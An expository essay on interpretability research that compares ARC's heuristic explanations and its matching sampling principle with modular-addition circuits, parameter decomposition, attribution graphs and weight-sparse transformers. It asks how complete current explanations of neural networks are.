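ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which the first estimate is wrong. A circuit outputs TRUE if x₁ and x₂ are both true and x₂ and x₃ are both true, and each input is true half the time. Each of the two conditions holds a quarter of the time, so an analyst who treats them as independent estimates that the circuit outputs TRUE 1/16 of the time. But x₂ appears in both conditions, so only three inputs have to be true. Accounting for this raises the estimate to 1/8, which is exact.

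A heuristic explanation of the loan network with 100 small unexplained terms would treat the terms' signs as coin tosses instead of assuming the worst case. If someone later found that most of the terms are negative for self-employed applicants, the estimate for those applicants would have to change.

Researchers who study circuits make the same kind of assumption. In one image network, a curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one, and it seems natural to say that the first helps to explain the second. A formal guarantee would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the first one's effect. Researchers usually assume there isn't one unless they have seen evidence that there is.

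In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) tried the approach on the kind of network Gross and colleagues had studied, which finds the largest of several numbers. Wu followed roughly the same reasoning as their cubic proof but estimated the small errors instead of bounding them. According to ARC, the estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven lower bounds. This is encouraging, but an estimate for one network can be close by luck, and unlike a lower bound, it can be too high.

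### Surprise accounting

Gross and colleagues had no agreed way to weigh a proof's length against the tightness of its bound. ARC measures the corresponding qualities of a heuristic explanation in bits, so that it can add them:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, meaning facts about the network that could easily have been otherwise. A fact with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and a fact with probability 1/8 adds three. The second term measures how improbable the network's behaviour still is given the explanation.

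ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight inputs feed two tree-shaped halves with seven AND or OR gates each, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

| What the analyst has noticed | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise given the explanation (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
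| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs are 256 bits of surprise. The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so noticing it is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, which reduces the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits.

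The analyst finds the pattern of NOT gates by comparing the two halves at each of their 15 pairs of corresponding positions. In the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one of the two positions has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, either both positions have one or neither does. Each of the 15 pairs could have been of either kind, so describing the pattern takes 15 bits.

As a result, each of the first gates in one half receives the opposite inputs to the corresponding gate in the other half. If one gate of a pair is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are also opposites, but if both are the same kind, their outputs differ only half the time. An analyst who hasn't yet looked at the kinds of gate must allow for both cases, so the correlation between the two halves weakens from −1 to −0.5. It halves again at each of the next two layers, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. This raises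 the probability of a TRUE output from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The 15 bits therefore give a reduction of barely more than 15 bits.

They are worth more once the analyst notices that every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other, which takes 7 more bits. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so one half is the negation of the other. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. This explanation is also a proof, unlike the two before it.

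### How this differs from description length

Total surprise resembles the two-part codes of the minimum description length (MDL) principle, and ARC says it is very similar to a related statistical measure, the Bayesian information criterion. But ARC says total surprise and MDL have different purposes. MDL chooses a model for some data. Given the circuit's 256 outputs, it would choose a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit is the best description of the outputs, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit's gates produce them.

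For the loan network, MDL would select the rule about income and debts because it is a short description of the decisions. With surprise accounting, we would start from the weights and try to explain why they produce decisions that follow the rule 95% of the time. The explanation might be that certain weights subtract debts from income and the rest mostly cancel out. A rule can therefore be short and have high fidelity without explaining why the network follows it.

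### When to stop looking for a better explanation

ARC's accounting also suggests that an explanation is complete when its total surprise equals the number of bits of optimisation that produced the behaviour, because there is then no reason to expect a better explanation. Bits of optimisation measure how strongly someone selected for the behaviour when choosing or building the network. For example, a person who tries about 1,000 random circuits to find one with some property has applied about 10 bits of optimisation, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

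The circuit's designer chose one half at random, made a negated copy of it as the other half, and joined the two with an OR gate. About one in 2²³ (8.4 million) random circuits of the same shape would have both the final OR and all 22 matches between the halves. The explanation accounts for exactly these 23 binary choices, so it covers the structure that the designer put in and leaves no structure to explain, unless the design had some other redundancy or another pattern arose by chance.

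This standard allows explanations that treat much of a network's behaviour as random. If a circuit computed a good cryptographic function, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating its outputs as random. If a network has memorised a list of facts, that list is also a good enough explanation of its behaviour, unless another explanation has a lower total surprise. For the same reason, a list of the loan rule's 20 unexplained exceptions could be acceptable.

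### A network with ten weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, applies the standard to trained networks. It is a collection of small networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent, meaning that after reading each number they compute new values for their hidden neurons from the old values and that number.

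For ARC, explaining such a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy (strictly, of its loss), deduced from its weights and structure rather than from sampled runs. If the network must choose among ten positions, a guess of 10% before any analysis is already a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one. ARC considers a network fully understood when the estimate's total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

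The first network ARC analyses has two hidden neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to pick the smaller one. It makes about one error in 13,000. ARC also built an ideal version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. When this version reads 5 and then 3, its hidden neurons hold max(0, 3 − 5) = 0 and max(0, 5 − 3) = 2. Its output scores are −2 for the first position and 2 for the second, so it correctly picks the second.

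The trained network does nearly the same thing. Plotted on a plane with x₀ and x₁ as the axes, its possible inputs fall into six wedges. In each wedge, the difference between the two output scores is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that vary from wedge to wedge. The network is right if this difference is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. In four of the wedges, it is enough to know which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal there. ARC counted the checks as follows.

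| Check | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ are equal to within 1 part in 2¹¹, in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The remaining error comes from the slight difference between a₀ and a₁ near the line. A difference of 1 part in 2,048 implies an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas measuring such a rare error would take tens of thousands of runs of the network.

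The surprise given the explanation is close to zero, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation in training, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

The analysis checks each of the six wedges in turn. This is possible only because there are so few, and the number of such regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the computation. For a much deeper network, an explanation of this kind would contain far more bits of surprise than there are bits in the weights. The bits in the weights are an upper limit on the optimisation, so ARC would not count the explanation as a full understanding.

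### Why five neurons were not enough

The next network has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries in the weights. Its estimates were about as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, although it is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

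A network with 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC did not fully explain this network, but it did work out what several neurons do. One roughly stores the largest of the numbers before the latest one. Another stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Three more each store a maximum minus the latest number. The first uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, the second leaves out the second most recent number, and the third leaves out the third most recent.

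These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for the task because they show where the largest number is and what the second-largest is. In the sequence 3, 9, 4, 7, the maximum is 7 if the 9 is left out and 9 if any other number is. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time.

Many interpretability papers would present this as an explanation of the trained network. ARC calls it incomplete because it covers only 5 of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have many more connections. The hand-built network has more hidden neurons than the trained one, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complex neurons. Above all, nobody can deduce the network's 95.3% accuracy from these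 descriptions. They make it plausible that the network is good at the task, but they would fit an accuracy of 80% just as well.

ARC published the network and posed a challenge: estimate its accuracy mechanistically, with errors no larger than random sampling would give for the same amount of computation. One estimate could be right by chance, so the method has to work on average over versions of the network with noise added to the weights.

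At least two readers attempted the challenge. One found a simple formula that closely fits the activations of four neurons. Another, Martin Keane, sorted the neurons into groups, including "comparators", and found that one neuron compares each new number with the largest so far. He also found that the network's accuracy rises to 100% when all inputs except the two largest are set to zero, so its errors depend on the other eight numbers. ARC encouraged one of these analyses but asked for correlations deduced from the network's weights rather than observed by running it.

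Nobody seems to have met the challenge yet. When ARC announced a related contest later in 2026, it still described even tiny trained networks as challenging for such methods. An ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity that year, said the organisation did not fully understand any non-trivial problem involving this kind of structure.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC now pays less attention to total surprise and more to whether a mechanistic estimate can compete with random sampling, which is a more practical test. Sampling is hard to beat. If an analyst averages a network's outputs on N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by N. For the 432-weight network, 10,000 runs would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, even if the analyst understood nothing about the network.

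The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that understanding can always do at least as well. For any kind of network, there should be an estimation procedure that does the following for any setting of the weights, if someone supplies it with a suitable explanation:

- It takes about as much computation as N runs of the network, for any N.
- Its squared error is at most the variance of the outputs divided by N.
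- It is mechanistic.

The explanation may not be much longer than the list of weights.

ARC gives an example of why an explanation might be complete without a proof. Suppose a circuit has 100 yes-or-no inputs, a simple analysis predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, and the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the discrepancy. ARC argues that something must have caused it. Perhaps different parts of the circuit share inputs, in which case the explanation can include this and the estimate can be adjusted for it.

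Or perhaps only the first ten inputs affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations by accident, with no further explanation. An estimator given the fact that only these ten inputs matter can still get the exact answer by running all 1,024 combinations, with about a tenth of the computation.

When a network has a lot of structure, someone who understands it can estimate the probability of a rare failure with far fewer runs than sampling would need. Suppose a network makes a catastrophic mistake only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. An analyst who knows this can estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the same probability by sampling the network directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. ARC is mainly interested in rare catastrophic failures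 of this kind, which might never occur during testing.

### The loophole and its repair

The principle as stated so far has a loophole. The explanation could be "the average output is 0.953", and the estimator could repeat that number. The estimate would be perfect and the explanation very short, but nobody would have learned how the network works.

ARC's repair is to ask a question that the writer of the explanation can't foresee. It divides the network's input into two parts, a context c and the rest, x. The explanation is fixed first. Somebody then picks a context at random, and the estimator has to give the network's average output in that context. In symbols,

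E[(G(c) − A(c))²] ≤ E[V(c)] / N,

where G(c) is the estimate, A(c) is the network's true average output in context c, V(c) is the variance of its outputs there, and E is the average over contexts.

For the loan network, the context might be everything on an application except the debts. Without knowing the debts, the estimator would have to calculate how likely the network is to approve this applicant. The overall approval rate of 50% would be little help. Listing an answer for every context would be another way to cheat, but the list would be too long, because there are far more possible applications than weights in the network.

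The repair also makes the test more sensitive to patterns in a residual. An explanation of the loan network that ignored the refusals of new businesses could still give the right overall approval rate if other errors offset the omission. But it would give the wrong answer whenever the context described a new business with a good income.

The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts. ARC considers accuracy in every context too strict a requirement, since a context might contain an arbitrary computer program for the network to run, and an explanation written in advance could hardly cover every program. With averaging, the loan network's six-digit trigger would barely affect the score, because so few applications contain it. ARC hopes to deal with such cases by choosing inputs that make failures more likely and by searching thoroughly for structure, but an estimate that assumes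 no structure by default can be wrong if the search misses some.

### Estimates for random networks

The best evidence for the principle so far comes from untrained, layered networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses the weights of a particular network to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running the network on any inputs.

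The algorithm works out the distribution of activations in one layer, uses it to approximate the distribution in the next, and repeats this until it reaches the output. For example, if the input to a ReLU unit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An analyst would need over 300,000 random samples to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.001.

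In a whole network, the units also affect each other. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues describe each layer by the cumulants of its activations, which are the averages, variances, correlations, and further numbers that measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. Keeping more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

They proved that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, sampling needs more computation than the algorithm, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes that the non-linear functions are polynomials, which ReLU is not. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare outputs.

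The method gets worse as networks get deeper. ARC acknowledges this and launched the 2026 contest to find improvements, starting with random networks that have eight hidden layers. The results so far seem mixed. In *predicting a network without running*, contestant jamesrahenry reports that carefully designed sampling was still the best method in the first main round.

The evidence from trained language models is also mixed. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes experiments on estimating the probability of rare outputs from transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the model's internals did better than simple sampling but worse than more sophisticated methods that only ran the model.

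Trained networks are a harder case for the principle because training puts structure into the weights. For a random network, the estimator can use the assumption that there is no structure, which is usually correct. For a trained network, someone has to find the structure and supply it as an explanation, and ARC has not yet managed this for a network with 432 weights.

### Surprising compared with what?

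The number of bits in an explanation depends on the "reference class", the set of alternatives the analyst considers. In ARC's circuit, the final OR gate takes one bit to specify because the analyst thinks an AND was equally likely. If only one gate in eight were an OR in circuits of this kind, it would take three bits.

The choice can matter much more than this. The following calculation does not come from ARC. Suppose the analyst considers all circuits with the same shape as ARC's, in which every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR and every possible NOT is present half the time. One can work out how many of them always output TRUE by first moving all the NOTs down to the inputs. Let p be the chance that two corresponding parts of the halves, joined by an OR, always give TRUE. For a pair of inputs, p is 1/2. One layer further up, the chance is

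p²/2 + (1 − (1 − p)²)/4.

The first term covers pairs with one AND and one OR, which need both of the pairs below them to give TRUE. The second covers pairs of ORs, which need only one. Pairs of ANDs never work. After three layers the chance is 0.098, and it halves to 0.049 because the final gate must also be an OR.

About one circuit in 20 of this shape therefore always outputs TRUE, often even though its two halves are not negations of each other. An analyst who uses these circuits as the reference class would assign the circuit's behaviour a surprise of log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, before any explanation. ARC gets 256 bits because it treats the 256 outputs as separate coin tosses.

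The same calculation shows how hard it is to count bits of optimisation. The designer of the circuit fixed 23 binary choices. But someone who tried random circuits until one always output TRUE would need only about 20 attempts, or 4.3 bits, and might end up with the same circuit. By ARC's standard, the 23-bit explanation would be complete if the circuit was designed and incomplete if it was found by random search, even though in both cases it proves that the circuit always outputs TRUE.

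Training is even harder to measure than a random search. The weights give only a loose upper limit. If each weight takes 32 bits, the limit is 320 bits for the network with ten weights (eight times the surprise of ARC's explanation) and 13,824 bits for the network with 432 weights.

ARC acknowledges that much of its surprise accounting is still ambiguous or informal, and it wants to allow explanations that use several reference classes. It responds to the problem of optimisation by proposing to build the explanation while the network trains. An algorithm would process each training step and record structure as it appears, using about as much computation as the training itself. It would then also have a record of how the network was selected. For example, if somebody had tried millions of networks and kept the one with the most unusual average output, the algorithm could report this, although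 nobody could verify it from the weights alone.

### What "mechanistic" means

The matching sampling principle requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Without this requirement, the principle would be trivial, because the estimator could just use random sampling. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

The researcher at ARC illustrates the rule with a problem about prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If an analyst checks a million of these numbers and their scores add up to −1,000, treating them as a sample gives an estimated average of −0.001. A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that the scores are independent and average zero. Under that assumption,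 the checked scores give no information about the rest, which are still expected to average zero, so the total of −1,000 is divided by 2³⁰ to give about −0.000001.

If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is better. But if every number had a score of −1 for a reason nobody had pointed out, sampling would reveal this almost at once, while the mechanistic estimate would stay close to zero. ARC accepts this consequence. It thinks such a pattern must have a reason, and that the estimate should change only when someone supplies that reason.

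The two methods can run the same checks and differ only in the number they divide by, which makes the distinction clear in simple cases. It is less clear for a procedure with many stages, where an analyst might use sampled activations to choose what to examine and then deduce the rest. ARC allows random choices about what to examine. It says its researchers' opinions about what counts as mechanistic are firm enough to guide their work, but outsiders would find it hard to settle a disputed case.

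### An explanation nobody can read

The explanations ARC hopes to find may be useless to a person. ARC expects them to be in some formal language, and they may be as long as the list of weights and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would read them and produce the estimates. ARC contrasts this with most interpretability research, which aims for a partial understanding that people can share. It says its own approach is perhaps not "interpretability" at all.

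ARC responds that people need the estimates more than the explanation. A bank could use a reliable estimate of how often its network would approve a fraudulent application without reading the derivation, but an applicant who wanted to know why the network refused a loan could not rely on an estimate alone. The explanation also wouldn't be a rule that a person could apply, but it could show how far such a rule holds. If an analyst proposed the rule about income and debts, a mechanistic estimator could calculate how often the network departs from it, and in which contexts.

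All of this assumes that good explanations exist and that someone can find them. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, treats these as separate assumptions. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result of this kind. He thinks it less than 50% likely that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

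## How complete are the explanations that researchers now produce?

ARC has not yet fully explained a network with 432 weights. Three years before ARC published that network, other researchers announced that they had fully reverse-engineered one with over 200,000 weights. This is partly because the larger network has a more regular task, and partly because the two groups meant different things by "fully".

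The larger network adds whole numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It learned to add nearly all the other pairs correctly, and the researchers set out to find how.

They found that the network places each number on a circle. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Its attention and MLP layers then combine two numbers according to the identity

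cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. The last step gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

added up over five frequencies with a different weight for each. The right answer gets the highest score. A single frequency would leave near-ties. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, but at frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99.

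This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also fitted simple formulas to the 512 MLP neurons. The formulas worked well for 433 of them, and replacing those neurons with the formulas raised the network's loss by only 3%. When the researchers removed everything except the five frequencies from the scores, the loss fell by 70%.

Deleting what the formula misses makes the network slightly better at adding. The deleted part may still have a pattern, because the improvement shows only that it was no use for the task. The edited network is also a slightly inaccurate description of the original, because it adds better than the original does.

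### Later work on modular addition

Nanda and colleagues showed that the products in the identity are present in the MLP's activations, but not how the neurons compute them, and ReLU units can't multiply two numbers directly. A later team described the MLP in a similar network by listing what it does for every pair of inputs, which is accurate but doesn't compress anything. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues left the MLP a black box, and explains it as approximating an integral, with each neuron contributing one term to the sum.

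*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims a "full mechanistic interpretation" of a simpler kind of network that adds modulo 23. Each of its 512 neurons uses one frequency and has its own starting angle. A single neuron gives a noisy and biased signal, but the starting angles of neurons with the same frequency are spread almost evenly round the circle, so their errors cancel and the correct answer gets the highest score, as in a majority vote. The proofs mostly cover networks whose neurons square their inputs, whereas the trained networks use ReLU.

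This result is relevant to the difficulty Gross and colleagues had with compact proofs, where small errors seemed to cancel for no reason that anyone could state briefly. In He and colleagues' networks, the neurons' errors cancel for a reason, and an explanation that treated them as noise would have left that reason out.

Networks can learn to add in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks similar to Nanda and colleagues' often learn a different algorithm, which works from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Some networks run several imperfect copies of it at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both algorithms are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that several remainders can together identify a number. For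 example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Whether the two papers' explanations conflict depends on how much detail each is meant to capture.

Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a messier method, because nearly every frequency appeared in their weights. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the earlier analysis, which could not express the simple pattern the networks use. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their positions in this list, 2 and 3, and read off the fifth entry, which is 5, the same as 12 modulo 7. When the analysis puts the numbers in this kind of order, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding positions.

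Researchers can also find a good algorithm in a network that doesn't perform it successfully. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained on sums with many wrong labels got only 0.40% of answers right, while idealised networks built from the angles in their weights got 95.8% right. The researchers conclude that the algorithm was already present in a rough form. But the idealised version is a very poor description of what the networks output, and judging it by its accuracy at addition would not reveal this.

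### A language model in 9,972 parts

Unlike modular addition, language modelling doesn't have one right answer for every input or a theory that mathematicians already knew. Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless tried to decompose a language model, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition. The model has four layers and 67 million weights. They divided its 24 main weight matrices into rank-1 parts, of which 9,972 are in use. They did not divide the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back, which hold more than half of the weights.

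A second network predicts how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training makes these predictions as low as possible while requiring that removing unimportant parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the model's output unchanged. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and ones found by searching for those that change the output most. On average, about 205 parts (2%) have any importance for a given token.

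The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts active. The last column gives the pretraining compute recovered, measured by how far through its training the original model was when it reached the same loss as the reconstructed model.

| Active parts | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
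| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The losses look similar but the percentages don't, because a language model makes most of its progress early in training. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8. The first 8% of training lowered the loss from about this level to 3.02, and the remaining 92% lowered it by only another 0.31. The last 18% lowered it by about 0.01.

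The same result can look excellent or poor depending on the scale. On a scale where 0% means giving every token the same probability and 100% means matching the original model, the version that recovers 12% of the compute would score 97%. I think the 12% figure better shows what the explanation leaves out, since anyone can predict much of a text from simple facts such as which words are common.

The parts judged unimportant can't all be noise. Deleting such parts improved the loss in the network that adds, but here it leaves the model only as good as the original was after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that few researchers report this measure. The one comparison they found is an SAE with 16 million latents that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and left it as good as it was after 10% of its training, though percentages for such different models may not be comparable.

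The decomposition also fails under adversarial attack. The attack searches step by step for the most harmful combination of parts to weaken or remove, choosing only from those that the second network scored as unimportant. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions is 0.83, and the text the model writes still makes some sense. The divergence rises to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. The last two figures are worse than if the model gave every token the same probability.

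Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this so that they can combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the model's prediction for one sentence and another set explains its prediction for a second, the two sets together should still produce both predictions. Without some robustness, a thousand correct explanations of single sentences might not combine into an explanation of the model.

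But they don't want complete robustness. An attacker can line up many tiny, random effects in circuits that are otherwise idle, much as a compact proof has to assume that small errors all point the same way. An explanation that survived this would have to include the idle circuits and would be much longer. They suggest asking which ablations people will realistically perform, and on which inputs. They concede that a description without the idle circuits is only "mostly" faithful to the mechanism, and they haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

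### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Researchers can know which parts a prediction needs without knowing how those parts work together. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how their model closes an angle bracket after "<u, v". Their simplified diagram has 14 parts, and the full diagram is far more intricate. Removing two of the 14 parts lowered the probability of ">" from 55% to 5%, so those two clearly matter.

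These diagrams are called attribution graphs. Each arrow records how strongly one part of the model influenced another on one input. For a loan applicant, the graph might show that income raised the score by 40 and debts lowered it by 25, but not what the score would be if the income doubled. Bushnaq and colleagues call their own explanations incomplete because nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone.

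In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs for much larger models, including ones in commercial use. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE. Each of its latents takes the activations at one layer as input and helps predict the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and later ones. The researchers then replace the MLPs with the transcoder and, for each prompt, add error nodes that correct the transcoder's errors. The resulting graph reproduces the original output exactly, but the corrections are copied from the original model, so the error nodes don't explain any of its behaviour.

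Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on these corrections. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced to the input tokens through latents alone. Suppose 70% of the influence on an output comes from one latent and 30% from an error node, and 80% of the influence on that latent comes from the tokens and 20% from an earlier error node. The replacement score is 70% × 80% = 56%. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight given to influential nodes. In the 18-layer model mentioned earlier, the replacement score was 61%.

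Even an explanation that scored 100% would be incomplete. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) notes that these graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. Later work made progress on this but did not usually find simple circuits. The connections between latents are also too noisy to read across all inputs at once, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt.

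The graph may also describe the transcoder's computation rather than the original model's. A transcoder has a different architecture from the MLPs it replaces, so it can reach the same result by steps the original could not take. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem because its parts add up to the model's own weights. In Bushnaq and colleagues' tests, it also gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both methods towards the same objective.

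### Models trained to be easier to explain

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the method used to explain it. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task to a set standard. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

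One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, each a single neuron or channel, and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model chooses.

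Gao and colleagues found that the model could still do the task when they fixed everything outside a circuit at its average activation (mean ablation), and that performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit. They acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

A circuit for nested lists gave a stronger kind of evidence, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict when the model would fail. The model has to decide whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later attention head applies a threshold to the average. The average gets diluted as the text grows, so the researchers expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on such lists too. An unmatched bracket in a comment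 before the list also caused the model to make errors, as the circuit implied.

These explanations leave out the rest of the model. The quotation-mark components have 41 connections to other parts, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Some nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The researchers examined only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

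*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) starts from individual weights instead of tasks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of the ordinary models it tested. This is a step towards explaining a model without choosing a behaviour in advance. But the same weight can contribute differently to several circuits, so a list of explained weights does not yet explain what the model does.

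Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable ordinary models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect, and they call the results preliminary.

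### What the tests leave unchecked

The results are hard to rank because each explains something different.

| Result | What it explains | Inputs covered | Main remainder | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition (Nanda and colleagues) | The steps of one small network | All 12,769 pairs | 5% of the variance in scores; how the MLP multiplies | Deleting frequencies |
| Parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Which parts each prediction needs | General text | A loss gap of 0.23; how the parts interact | Random and adversarial ablation |
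| Attribution graphs (Anthropic) | Influences between latents | One prompt at a time | Error nodes; attention patterns | Replacement and completeness scores |
| Weight-sparse circuits (Gao and colleagues) | Simple choices in Python code | Examples written for each task | The rest of the model | Mean ablation inside and outside the circuit |

*Evaluating Explanations* offers a broader checklist of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science. Accuracy on the data at hand is one, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three others most important: simplicity, success on new data (which they call fruitfulness), and being hard to vary.

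An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve it. Formally, it has to be a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy means the probability that the explanation gives to the data. With both terms in bits, this is the total message length from the MDL principle with its sign reversed. The rule "approve if income exceeds debts" is easy to vary, because adding the clause about new businesses shortens the message. Once the clause is there, naming a single exception takes about 10 bits and saves about 6, so that change would make the explanation worse.

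By these criteria, SAEs do well on accuracy and partly satisfy simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that SAEs are easy to vary, since researchers can enlarge the dictionary without much justification, and some latents hardly affect the output. Work on circuits makes claims that an intervention could refute, but it does badly at unification because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time and give no credit to an explanation that covers two behaviours with the same components. It also seldom appeals to general laws about which circuits a network will contain. Compact proofs meet more of the criteria than the other methods, though so far only for small networks.

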